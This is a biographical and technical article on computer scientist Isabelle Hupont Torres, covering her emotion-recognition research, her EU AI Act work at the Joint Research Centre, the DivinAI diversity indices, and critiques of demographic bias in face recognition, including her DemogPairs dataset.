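# Isabelle Hupont Torres: from affective computing to the EU Joint Research Centre

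## Career, collaborators and the setting of the work

Isabelle Hupont Torres is a Spanish telecommunications engineer and computer scientist who specialises in software that analyses human faces. For about fifteen years she built it at universities, a technology institute and a company that sells face recognition, first to recognise emotions and later to recognise people. In 2021 she moved to the European Commission, where she studied how a new law on artificial intelligence should apply to such software. Since 2025 she has advised Spain's science minister. She publishes as Isabelle Hupont and as I. Hupont Torres.

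She built the kind of systems whose regulation she later studied. In her papers on regulation, she takes up questions she had already faced when building them: what data went into a system, for whom it fails, and what people will use it for.

Hupont started in affective computing, the study and building of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. In *How diverse is the ACII community?* (2021), Hupont, Tolan and colleagues trace the name to Rosalind Picard, an American engineer who set out the field's aims in the 1990s. Some researchers in the field detect emotion from faces, voices, gestures or bodily signals such as heart rate. Others make robots and animated characters appear to feel emotion.

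### The Joint Research Centre and the AI Act

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers publish in journals and advise the officials who draft and apply EU policy, but the centre does not make law. Ballario, Calza and colleagues describe its mission as "independent, evidence-based science for policy" in a 2026 JRC publication.

The AI Act was the law most relevant to Hupont Torres's work. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, the year she arrived. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft's rules vary with risk, and its system of conformity checks comes from EU product safety law. The European Parliament and the member states then spent three years amending the text. They adopted it in 2024, and it came into force on 1 August that year, as *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break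 the Publication Norms* (2025) records.

The Commission describes the Act as having four risk levels. The top level is a short list of prohibited practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers may sell these only if the systems meet strict requirements, including for data quality, documentation and human oversight. The third level requires transparency, so people talking to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, faces few or no new obligations.

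A system's level depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use specified by its provider, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation all count as evidence of the intended purpose. Two products can therefore contain the same face-matching model but fall under quite different rules, because one unlocks its owner's phone and the other searches a crowd for a suspect.

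Hupont Torres's JRC papers on the Act date from 2022 and 2023 and analyse drafts, so their legal statements need to be checked against the 2024 text before anyone relies on them. The papers give their authors' views, not the Commission's, and JRC publications routinely carry a notice to this effect. For example, *El ecosistema de asesoramiento científico y técnico a las políticas públicas* (Cañibano and Real-Dato, 2023), an outside expert report for the JRC on scientific advice in Spain, includes a notice that the evidence presented implies no policy position of the Commission.

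### From Zaragoza to Madrid

Hupont Torres earned all her degrees at the University of Zaragoza: telecommunications engineering in 2006, a master's in computer science and systems engineering in 2008 and a doctorate in computer science in 2010. According to her *CV*, her doctoral thesis was on emotional facial sensing and "multimodal fusion", which combines signals from several channels, such as a face and a written message, into one estimate of what a person feels.

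From 2005 to 2007 she was a research student in the university's computer graphics group, where she wrote algorithms for recognising emotion and built them into Maxine, an engine for running three-dimensional virtual characters. Two computer scientists at Zaragoza who had helped to create Maxine, Sandra Baldassarri and Eva Cerezo, became her first regular co-authors. They brought expertise in graphics and human-computer interaction, and a use for emotion recognition, since a virtual character that can detect a user's mood can adapt its replies. In 2023 Baldassarri co-authored Hupont Torres's proposal for use case cards, a one-page format for describing one use of an AI system.

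She wrote her doctorate while working at the Aragon Institute of Technology (ITAINNOVA), a technology centre in Zaragoza where she managed research projects from 2007 to 2015. She led its research on multimodal interaction between people and machines and ran its user-experience laboratory, which used eye tracking, body tracking and facial expression analysis to measure how people respond to a product. Much of the work there had little to do with emotion. It covered smart homes, interactive television, logistics and factories, and included private contracts to add AI to the products of small local firms. Between 2011 and 2015 she also taught AI, computer graphics and computer vision as an associate professor at San Jorge University, near Zaragoza.

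In 2015 she moved to Paris, where she spent two years as a senior researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Intelligents et de Robotique, a robotics institute of Sorbonne University and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. She developed facial expression recognition fast enough for a robot or virtual human to use during a conversation. Her main collaborator was Mohamed Chetouani, a professor at the institute who works on social signal processing, the automatic analysis of non-verbal cues between people. Through this collaboration, she began to study synchrony (whether two parties coordinate the timing of their behaviour) and engagement, as well as individual facial expressions.

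Hupont Torres then moved into industry, and from 2017 to 2021 she was chief research officer of Herta Security, a face-recognition company in Barcelona. She managed projects on AI for urban security funded by the Commission and the Spanish government, researched deep learning for large-scale face recognition and crowd behaviour, and wrote patents. With Carles Fernández, a Herta colleague who had experience building commercial recognition systems, she made DemogPairs, a set of face images for testing whether recognition works equally well across demographic groups.

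This post is more relevant to her later work than any of her others, because police and security uses of face recognition were among the most disputed parts of the AI Act. It gave her inside knowledge of the industry but also a past stake in it, which is relevant when reading her views on how to regulate it. However, DemogPairs, from the same years, was an attempt to measure a fault in the technology.

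Hupont Torres was a scientific officer at the JRC's site in Seville from 2021 to 2025. Her CV lists research on virtual worlds and on trustworthy AI, the latter with a focus on affective computing, facial processing and biometrics. It also lists scientific support for several EU digital laws and the related technical standards. Her most important colleagues in the work on the AI Act were Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca. Gómez came from music technology at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and led HUMAINT, a JRC project on the effects of machine intelligence on people. She brought the wider programme on trustworthy AI that the face work fitted into, and co-wrote a survey of 60 applications of facial processing and the proposal for use case cards. Fernández Llorca, who also co-wrote the use case cards proposal, is an engineer who had worked on automated vehicles, a field where safety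 approval before sale has long been standard.

Some public pages are out of date about where she works now. The European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA) biography, *Isabelle Hupont Torres*, credits her with more than 80 scientific articles and more than 35 research projects, but still lists her at the JRC. Her CV lists her as a scientific advisor and member of the minister's cabinet at the Spanish Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities since 2025. A public profile in her own words, *Isabelle Hupont*, is consistent with the CV, as is a footnote to an October 2025 paper whose author line keeps the old JRC address.

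A cabinet here is a minister's private office. The decree on the ministry's structure in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2024), says the cabinet gives the minister political and technical support and ranks as a directorate-general, so the post differs from a seat on an independent scientific panel. When Hupont Torres joined, the minister was Diana Morant, who is also a telecommunications engineer, according to La Moncloa's *Minister for Science, Innovation and Universities*. Hupont Torres describes her role as contributing to the design of national science and innovation policy.

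### DivinAI: who takes part in AI conferences

Two lines of her JRC work lay outside the AI Act. One was DivinAI (Diversity in Artificial Intelligence), a public website with figures on the gender, country and type of employer of the people who write for, speak at and organise AI conferences. The project began before she joined the JRC. Freire, Porcaro and Gómez designed the indicators in *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2020) because conferences had launched mentoring schemes and travel grants but could not tell whether these made a difference. Hupont Torres later shared responsibility for the platform, which won one of the Commission's Diversity and Inclusion Awards in 2023.

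The indicators come from ecology. To describe the variety of life in a wood with one number, an ecologist can use the Shannon index,

H′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of all individuals that belong to species i. The index rises with the number of species and also with the evenness of their shares. Dividing H′ by the highest value it could take, which is ln S for S species, leaves a measure of evenness alone, the Pielou index, which runs from 0 to 1.

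DivinAI measures gender diversity with the Pielou index, treating women and men as the "species". It uses the same index for type of employer, with academia, industry and research centres as the categories. For geography, where the number of countries also matters, it uses the Shannon index, divided by 3.5 to bring it to a similar scale. The team calculates each index separately for authors, keynote speakers and organisers, then averages the results. A conference's overall score is the mean of its gender, employer and geography scores.

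Hupont, Tolan and colleagues measured diversity at ACII, the main conference on affective computing, across its eight editions from 2005 to 2019. Women made up about 30% of authors and of keynote speakers, and were a majority only among the 2019 organisers. The index of employer diversity fell from 0.70 in 2005 to 0.29 in 2019, and the researchers noted a strong absence of companies and applied research centres. A later study, *Measuring and fostering diversity in Affective Computing research*, extended the count to ten years of the field's leading journal.

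The gender index gives high scores even to uneven splits. A split of 30% women to 70% men scores 0.88 out of 1, so ACII's scores of 0.76 to 0.90 look much closer to parity than the percentages do. Averaging over roles can raise a conference's score further, because a handful of keynote speakers counts as much as all the authors together. At NeurIPS 2020, one of the largest machine learning conferences, Freire and colleagues found that women were 20% of authors in a sample of a tenth of the papers. Women were also 43% of keynote speakers and 47% of organisers, and the conference scored 0.90.

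Hupont, Gómez and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences*, ask whether simple percentages would be easier to understand. Percentages surely would be easier for gender. The researchers also acknowledge that volunteers or software infer gender, in only two categories, from names and sometimes photographs, and so mislabel some people. The data record the country of a person's employer, which may not be their country of origin. Conference organisers had mostly not uploaded figures, so the work fell to the DivinAI team. The researchers thought meaningful insights into diversity policies would take at least a decade of monitoring.

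### Virtual cities as a place to test rules

The other line of work concerned virtual worlds. In *Exploring the Potential of Citiverses for Regulatory Learning*, Hupont, Ponti and Schade (2025) ask whether regulators could try out rules in a "citiverse", a virtual world that mirrors a real city, stays synchronised with it and lets residents and officials enter as avatars. Marisa Ponti is at the University of Gothenburg, and Sven Schade is at the JRC.

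Regulators already have places to experiment. Engineers check a technology's performance in test beds, users help shape and try products in living labs, and firms run trials under modified rules in regulatory sandboxes. According to the paper, these tend to be local, slow and unsuited to dangerous scenarios. In a simulated city, officials could compare several versions of a traffic rule or rehearse a public health emergency without harming anyone.

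Few citiverses exist, so the case for them rests on their potential. The evidence comes from a May 2025 survey, for which the team invited 24 experts and received ten responses. Three respondents were JRC researchers, three were Commission policymakers, three advised the Spanish government and one advised the British government. They rated 26 research topics from 0 to 4. Simulating high-stakes scenarios ranked highest, with a median of 3 and full agreement. Scalable simulation methods were also in the top group, with a consensus score of 0.81 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description elsewhere of opinion on that topic as polarised.

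The respondents rated their own knowledge of citiverses as low, and Hupont and colleagues call the results indicative only. That seems right, because the survey can help set a research agenda but cannot show whether the idea works. A harder problem is that a regulator can learn from a simulation only what its model of the residents allows. An April 2026 JRC report on the makers of virtual worlds, by Boucher, Somia and colleagues including Hupont Torres and Schade, is discouraging on this point. Many of the developers they spoke to knew little about their end users, and measures against bias were often limited.

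### Public comments

Science Media Centre España, which gathers experts' reactions for journalists, has one comment from Hupont Torres on its page *Isabelle Hupont Torres*, about the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the prize for work that underlies machine learning with neural networks. Hupont Torres called their contributions undisputed but had reservations about the prize. She argued that AI is fundamentally engineering, so perhaps it was time for a Nobel Prize in engineering. She also pointed to the decades of incremental work by a whole community behind the two laureates. She regretted the lack of women among the winners of such awards, citing the 2022 Princess of Asturias prize, which went to four men as "fathers of AI".

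The comment does not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, though Hinton had been warning of it publicly since 2023. Hupont Torres's public profile does not mention it either. The profile lists the regulation of trustworthy AI and virtual worlds as her focus at the Commission, and diversity in science and engineering as a commitment outside her job. Neither text shows whether she considers the danger serious or remote.

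## Recognising emotion from faces

For her 2010 doctorate, Hupont Torres built a system that takes a picture of a face and returns a position on a map of emotions. She and her colleagues in Zaragoza also made versions for video and for online chats, where people type as well as show their faces. Ballano, Hupont and two colleagues explained how it works in two papers from 2011. *Continuous Facial Affect Recognition from Videos* covers the face, and *Scalable Multimodal Fusion for Continuous Affect Sensing* adds other channels, such as typed text. Sergio Ballano Pablo, a colleague at the Aragon Institute of Technology, then tested the combined system in his master's thesis.

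### From a face to a point on a plane

A commercial tracking program called faceAPI first locates points on the eyebrows, eyes and mouth. The system measures distances and angles between these points and compares them with the same person's neutral face, so it needs a neutral picture of each user before it can start. Without that comparison, it might misread someone with naturally low eyebrows as angry.

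The measurements go to five classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. One is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) and another is a decision tree (C4.5). RIPPER learns if-then rules, Naïve Bayes combines probabilities as if the measurements were independent, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups. Each makes different mistakes, so a combination is less likely to fail than any single classifier. A voting scheme turns their outputs into a confidence value, CV(Eᵢ), for each of seven categories. These are "neutral" and the six emotions the American psychologist Paul Ekman called basic: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise.

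Many systems of the period reported only the winning label. Hupont, Cerezo and Baldassarri argued in *Sensing facial emotions in a continuous 2D affective space* (2010) that labels are poor at representing blended emotions and differences of intensity. A program that has only labels also cannot average "surprise" and "anger", or describe a face changing from one to the other.

They therefore used the evaluation-activation space, a plane with two axes. Evaluation runs from negative to positive feeling. Activation runs from passive to active, according to how strongly the emotion disposes a person to act. The psychologist Cynthia Whissell had already given about 9,000 emotional words a position on these axes in her *Dictionary of Affect in Language*, so each of Ekman's emotions had coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ). The system places a face at the centre of mass of the seven categories, using the confidence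 values as weights:

x = Σ xᵢCV(Eᵢ) / Σ CV(Eᵢ)

y = Σ yᵢCV(Eᵢ) / Σ CV(Eᵢ)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose joy sits at (0.8, 0.4), surprise at (0.2, 0.8) and neutral at (0, 0), and the classifiers give a face confidence values of 0.6 for joy, 0.3 for surprise and 0.1 for neutral. The confidences sum to 1, so

x = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54

y = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.48

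The face lands between joy and surprise, pleasant and fairly active. A label would have said "joy" and thrown the rest away.

The averaging has drawbacks, though. A confidence value measures how certain a classification is, not how strong the emotion is. If joy and sadness receive similar confidence values, the point falls somewhere in the middle of the plane, where it looks like a mild emotion or none. A weighted average also always falls within the polygon whose corners are the seven categories. Ballano Pablo (2011), in *Evaluación de un Sistema Multimodal de Reconocimiento de Emociones*, found that disappointment, irritation and despair all lie outside it, so the face system gets them wrong however clearly a person shows them.

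The Zaragoza group chose not to train a system on the plane directly because few databases had faces with evaluation and activation scores, and the people who assigned such scores disagreed widely. Databases with labels were larger and more reliable. In *Continuous Prediction of Spontaneous Affect from Multiple Cues and Modalities*, Nicolaou, Gunes and Pantic (2011) did use the direct approach, predicting positions on a similar plane from the face, shoulder movements and sound in recordings of spontaneous behaviour. This approach avoids the polygon but depends on the kind of scores that the Zaragoza group distrusted.

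### Following the point through a video

Each frame of a video gives a new point, and the points trace a path. The raw path is jagged because the tracker makes errors, and breaks off when a hand covers the face. The group dealt with both problems using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.

The filter keeps a running estimate of four numbers: the point's two coordinates and its velocity along each axis. At every frame it forecasts the next position by adding the velocity to the current position,

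xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ + noise,

and does the same for y. It then compares the forecast with the point that the face system has just measured and settles on a value between them, closer to whichever is less uncertain. A single wild measurement therefore moves the path only a little. The group called this model "emotional kinematics".

The tracker rates its own reliability from 0 to 1. When the rating drops below 0.5, the filter ignores the measurement and uses only its forecast, so the path continues while the face is hidden. This is reasonable for a second or two. But the forecast only extends the direction in which the emotion was already moving. If a person gets bad news with a hand over their face, the path will stay smooth but keep moving in the old, wrong direction until the hand comes down.

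### Adding text and emoticons

The other way to cover a gap is to use a different source of information. The group's chat program drew on video, typed messages and a set of 16 emoticons. The video gave 25 readings a second, while a user might pick an emoticon only once in several minutes.

Some designs merge the raw data from every channel before classifying anything, and have to retrain the whole system whenever someone adds a channel. Hupont Torres chose to let each channel reach its own conclusion first. Every channel converts its output to a point pᵢ on the plane, and the system takes a weighted average of the latest points:

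p(t) = Σ αᵢ(t)pᵢ / Σ αᵢ(t)

αᵢ(t) = bᵢcᵢe^(−dᵢ(t−t₀))

Here t₀ is the time of the channel's last reading, bᵢ is the general trust placed in the channel, cᵢ is the quality of that reading, and dᵢ sets how fast the reading's influence fades. The system drops the reading once αᵢ falls to 0.1.

The group set b at 0.65 for text, 0.87 for the face and 1 for emoticons, since an emoticon is the user's own report. For the face, c is the tracker's reliability rating. Text and emoticons fade at d = 0.035 per second, which halves their influence about every 20 seconds. An emoticon therefore counts for about 66 seconds and a message for about 53. Twenty seconds after an emoticon, its weight is about 0.50. If the tracker's rating for the face is then 0.8, the face's weight is 0.87 × 0.8 ≈ 0.70, so with no recent message the emoticon contributes about 42% of the result.

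Someone who wants to add a voice channel needs only to place its labels on the plane and choose its b, c and d, without changing the other channels. This is the plane's main practical benefit, and it is possible because shared coordinates make a sad message and a smiling face comparable. Yet averaging is a crude way to handle a conflict between channels. A sarcastic message with a smile may come out as roughly neutral, even though the conflict was the clue to the sarcasm. The fading rates are also guesses, because the group found no research to base them on and picked values that seemed to work.

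They demonstrated this with one conversation, in which a man called James is delighted with his new car and then admits he has dented it. The tracker lost his face for about 14 seconds. Text and emoticons cut the gap to about six seconds, which the Kalman filter filled in.

### How well it worked, and for whom

The first test used still pictures. Ballano and colleagues report tuning and testing the classifiers on 1,500 frames, each taken at the peak of an expression, from the FG-NET and MMI research databases. Accuracy was 97.62% for joy, 95.56% for surprise and 94.12% for disgust, but only 66.67% for sadness, which the system misclassified as neutral 20% of the time.

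These percentages may come from a test on fewer than 1,500 pictures. They match 41 out of 42 for joy and 10 out of 15 for sadness, and the smallest set that fits the whole table has 240 images. Perhaps the 1,500 includes the images used for training. If the test included only 15 sad faces, the true accuracy for sadness could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%.

The second test was closer to ordinary life. Three users recorded 15 videos on home webcams, with no special lighting, and picked out 127 key frames at the neutral moments and emotional peaks. Eighteen volunteers marked where on the plane they thought each face belonged. For each frame, the researchers drew the smallest ellipse that covered the volunteers' marks and counted the system as right if its point fell inside. They also used three easier criteria: whether the point was in the same quarter of the plane as the ellipse's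 centre, on the same side of the evaluation axis, or on the same side of the activation axis.

Ballano Pablo repeated the exercise on four chats, using 96 key frames from eight videos and adding a text channel. The table shows both sets of results.

| Criterion | Home videos, face only | Chats, face only | Chats, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ellipse | 61.90% | 59.38% | 68.75% |
| Same quarter of the plane | 74.60% | 75.00% | 77.08% |
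| Same side for evaluation | 79.37% | 82.29% | 83.33% |
| Same side for activation | 84.92% | 94.79% | 94.79% |

The ellipse is the most demanding criterion, but it becomes easier to meet when the volunteers disagree about an unclear face, because the ellipse grows. Ballano Pablo regards this as fair, since nobody should expect a machine to be more precise than people. It does make some of the successes easier to achieve. Results on the easier criteria also need to be compared with chance, because random guessing would be right about half the time on either axis.

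By the ellipse criterion, adding text and emoticons raised the system's score from 57 to 66 correct frames out of 96. The gain is probably real but smaller than it looks. The volunteers who marked the chat frames could also see the last two messages and any emoticons in them, evidence that the combined system had and the face-only system lacked.

Automatic tracking seems to have been the weak point. In Hupont Torres's thesis, a person located the facial points by hand, and Ballano Pablo cites its result as 73.73% by the ellipse criterion. Ballano Pablo blames much of the drop to 59.38% on the tracking program, faceAPI, which inferred the outline of the eyes from other points rather than detecting it. Surprise and anger both change that outline. The two figures come from different test material, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

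The 2011 papers nevertheless describe the system as able to analyse "any subject, male or female of any age and ethnicity", which the evidence does not support. The papers call the databases diverse, but they give no count of people by age or ethnicity and no accuracy for any group. The home videos show three people, whose age and background the papers do not report. A system could fail badly for older people, for example, and these tests would not reveal it. Comparing each face with its own neutral state may remove some differences between people, but the tests do not show whether it does. Hupont Torres later built a dataset, DemogPairs, to check this kind of claim for face recognition.

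### Does a face show what a person feels?

All of these tests compare the system with a database label or with the opinion of people looking at the face, and neither measures what the person felt. Better sampling would not remove this limit.

Ekman's theory seemed to close that gap. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts his best-known evidence. He asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in situations such as the death of their child, and Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy. The Papua New Guineans also recognised expressions posed by Americans. Many researchers concluded that the six basic emotions have universal facial signals.

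But those people were posing, so the experiment shows that two distant cultures share ideas about what a sad face looks like, but doesn't show how often sad people make one. According to *From seeing to showing* (2026), research has long focused more on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made this objection in a 2019 review. *Faking It Isn't Making It* cites the review to support the view that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but that the link is "weak and variable". For an emotion-reading machine to work, the link has to be reliable, meaning that people usually make the face when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise. But people also scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed.

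*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* measures the two conditions. The researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also read the same photograph differently when they knew the scenario. Because the actors were posing, the results are not direct evidence about felt emotion, but they are evidence against the idea that each emotion has one natural expression that anyone would produce in a detailed enough scenario.

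One good reply from defenders of emotional expressions is that weak links between expressions and emotions are still links. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, found that people were 28% more likely to raise their cheeks when amused than across the whole set. The paper describes such effects as small and notes that positive emotions resemble one another. Contrasts between the basic emotions are larger, and the paper cites a finding that people frown 200% more often when posing anger than when posing the others.

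A machine has to infer the emotion from the movement, so the relevant figure is the probability of an emotion given a movement. If all 22 positive emotions are equally common, raised cheeks increase the probability of amusement from 4.5% to 5.8%. With seven equally common basic emotions, a frown increases the probability of anger from 14% to about 33%, so guessing anger from every frown would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, even when the expressions are posed. Combinations of movements will give better results than single movements.

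The other reply comes from evolutionary psychology. In *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026) argue that emotions evolved to solve problems such as avoiding disease, and that showing an emotion is useful only sometimes. A parent gains by showing disgust at rotten food in front of a child, but an envious person usually gains nothing by showing envy. On this account, we should expect expressions to vary, and the variation is not an argument against evolved emotions. That may well be right, but it does not help the engineer, because some emotions may have a universal expression, others may have none, and people may display even the universal ones only in certain contexts.

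As of 2026, the two sides still disagree about whether basic emotions exist and how strongly emotions are linked to facial expressions, but neither gives much support to having a machine read one person's feelings from a single picture of their face. Averaging over many people is safer, because even a weak link can show that an audience liked one film more than another.

The plane answers only part of this, the complaint that six labels are too few, which was valid and is still current. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, compare giving a mixed emotion a single label to calling cyan either green or blue. They also show that two axes can be too few, because anger and disgust overlap on the plane, and they add a third axis for how much in control a person feels. None of this addresses whether a person's face shows what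 they feel. The Zaragoza system places emotions on the plane using the output of classifiers trained on faces labelled with Ekman's categories. If those classifiers label a scowl of concentration as anger, the system will give a precise position for anger the person does not feel.

The text and emoticons are a better answer than the plane because they supply some of the context that changes what a face means. It would also help to aim for something more modest, such as a virtual character that returns a smile without working out why the user smiled. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* argues that people can respond usefully to a face without working out its cause, and notes that the word "expression" assumes the cause is an emotion.

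### Muscle movements and mimicry in Paris

In Paris, Hupont Torres and Mohamed Chetouani built a detector that identifies facial movements without labelling the emotion. It uses action units, the individual muscle movements in a coding system that Ekman helped to create. Action unit 12, for example, pulls up the corners of the lips.

*Region-based facial representation for real-time Action Units intensity detection across datasets* (Hupont and Chetouani, 2019) describes a detector that grades the strength of facial movements, called action units. Most earlier research detected only whether a movement was present. The detector uses a different region of the face for each movement: the inner eyebrows for a frown, the area around the eyes for raised brows, and the mouth for a smile. It summarises the directions of the edges in that region, and a separate support vector machine for each action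 unit then assigns one of six grades from neutral to maximum. The method is simple enough to run in real time. Its overall score for agreement with the reference grades was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

A claim about how the lip corners move is much easier to check than a claim about happiness, because a trained person can look at the same picture and grade the movement. Researchers can then test separately, by experiment, what the movement means.

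Hupont Torres worked on one such experiment while in Paris. People tend to copy the expressions of those they like. If they also copy robots, a camera might measure how much they like a robot without a questionnaire. In *Does the Goal Matter?*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) asked 45 participants to name the emotions shown by a filmed human, a robot head, a film of that robot and a virtual character. Hupont Torres helped to design the study, created the artificial expressions and ran the detector on the participants' faces.

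In the first second of an expression, participants mimicked the human in 84% of trials and the artificial faces in 60%. Among the artificial faces, they liked the physical robot best and mimicked it least, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants who mimicked the artificial faces more were less sure which emotion they had seen. Perugia and colleagues suggest that people trying to identify an emotion copy the face to help them work it out, in which case copying is no longer a sign of liking. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and call for further work to test it.

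Another possible explanation is puzzlement. The researchers counted a tenth of a second of lowered eyebrows as mimicry of anger, but people also lower their eyebrows when they are puzzled.

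## Face recognition: demographic bias and the legal risk of each use

At Herta, Hupont Torres moved from recognizing emotions, which nobody can tell for certain from a photograph, to recognizing faces. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so researchers can count a face-recognition system's errors and see which people they affect.

### How a network compares two faces

Unlocking a phone is face verification, a one-to-one check of whether two images show the same person. Looking for a suspect in a crowd is face identification, a one-to-many search through a database of known people. Both use the same basic comparison, as Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, explain. Software finds the face in each image and aligns it to a standard position. A deep neural network then converts the face to an embedding, a list of numbers that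 acts as a position in a space with many dimensions. The program measures how close two embeddings a and b are, often by cosine similarity:

s = a·b / (|a||b|)

If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2s, so a higher similarity s means a shorter distance. The program declares a match when s reaches a threshold, τ.

It can accept pictures of two different people as the same person (a false match) or reject two pictures of the same person (a false non-match). Raising τ reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A false non-match may delay a traveller at a gate, while a false match may lead police to the wrong person, as in the wrongful arrest of a Black person in Detroit that Kotwal and Marcel mention.

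Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it until it places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. If the training set has few Asian women, the network may not learn to distinguish them well and may place pictures of different Asian women too close together. Using the same threshold for everyone then produces more false matches for them.

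A small shift in similarity scores can greatly increase the rate of false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores average 0.1 for pairs of different White men and 0.2 for pairs of different Asian women, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the threshold τ at 0.5, about 3 in 100,000 pairs of White men match falsely, compared with about 135 in 100,000 pairs of Asian women, more than 40 times as many.

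In its 2019 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often varied by factors below 3. On good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people.

### DemogPairs

At Herta, Hupont Torres built a test for demographic bias in face recognition. Hupont and Fernández (2019) released it as *DemogPairs*, a set of 10,800 facial images divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. They were also the first to measure how demographically unbalanced the popular public face datasets were.

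The test can compare every image with every other, which gives 10,800 × 10,799 / 2 = 58,314,600 pairs. The images show 600 people, 100 per group, with an average of 18 pictures each. If everyone has exactly 18, each group contains about 1.6 million pairs of images of different people. Having this many pairs helps because false matches are rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a group would have about 16 false matches.

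However, the number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Those 1.6 million pairs come from only 4,950 pairs of people, each photographed many times, so a few lookalikes could noticeably change a group's result. About 83% of the 58.3 million pairs cross group boundaries, and these are mostly easy because software seldom confuses a Black man with an Asian woman. An overall accuracy figure would therefore hide much of the problem, and the useful comparisons are within each group.

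Hupont and Fernández tested three well-known networks: SphereFace, FaceNet and ResNet50. According to *DemogPairs*, all three had a "very structured and damaging demographic bias".

Later tests on other images showed a similar pattern for two of these designs. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019) reports results for a ResNet-50 network on six groups divided by gender and ethnicity. With the threshold set to reject 0.1% of genuine pairs, the false match rate was 1.60% for the best group and 5.07% for the worst, and it was higher for women than for men in every ethnic group. The rates for VGG-Face, an older network, ranged from 7.99% to 23.66%. The newer network had lower rates for every group, but its worst rate was still about three times its best. In *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025), FaceNet and a newer system, ArcFace, both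 did worst on computer-generated East and Southeast Asian faces.

### Is an unbalanced training set to blame?

The evidence partly supports this explanation. In *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey of the field, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues found that software developed in Asia was better at recognising Asian faces and software developed in Europe was better at recognising Caucasian ones, so no group seemed inherently hard to recognise. But Kotwal and Marcel point out that most of this evidence comes from systems more than a decade old.

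More recent experiments show that using equal numbers of images from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) kept the number of women and men equal but varied each gender's share of the images. With equal shares, accuracy was 96.7% for men and 94.6% for women. When men had 80% of the images, accuracy for women fell to 89.4%. Accuracy was about equal when women had 70%. The test images had the same skew as the training images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training. Kotwal and Marcel report that Gwilliam and colleagues reduced racial gaps more by favouring African faces in training than by balancing the groups.

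Appearance explains some of what remains. Long hair and make-up hide or change parts of the face, beards affect the scores, and cameras often capture less contrast on darker skin. Kurz and colleagues, whose work Kotwal and Marcel review, found that the gap between women and men disappeared when both had the same visible attributes. This helps engineers find the cause, but the gap can still affect women at a border gate, where travellers' appearance isn't matched.

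The same problem affects DemogPairs. Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that the number of people and images in a test set has little effect on one-to-one accuracy, but that head pose, brightness and image quality do affect it. DemogPairs does not balance these three factors between groups. If its pictures of Black women were darker or blurrier than its pictures of White men, some of the measured bias would come from the photography.

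Wu and Bowyer built a test set that controls these factors and compared it with BFW, another demographically balanced set made from the same source of images. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that for White men in BFW, but 16 times in the controlled set. This suggests the critique is right that these factors inflate the measured gap, and they could inflate it in DemogPairs too. But photography cannot be the whole explanation, because a sixteenfold difference is still large.

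Whether newer systems are fairer depends on the measure. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the weakest network that Wu and Bowyer tested recognised 65.0% of genuine pairs of Asian women and 86.2% of those of White men. The strongest recognised 90.0% and 98.8%. The gap narrowed from 21 percentage points to 9, but failures fell proportionally more for White men, so the failure rate for Asian women rose from about 2.5 times that for White men to about 8 times.

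DemogPairs has more carefully assigned demographic labels than some larger datasets. Software often assigns these labels, and Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, show mathematically how its mistakes distort a fairness test. They put the accuracy of FairFace, a widely used labelling program, at 88% for four ethnic groups on one dataset. If two equally large groups have true error rates of 1% and 5%, and 12% of each group is in the wrong category, the measured rates become 1.48% and 4.52%, so a fivefold gap looks about threefold. Wu and Bowyer used FairFace for their labels, so even their controlled figures may be inaccurate.

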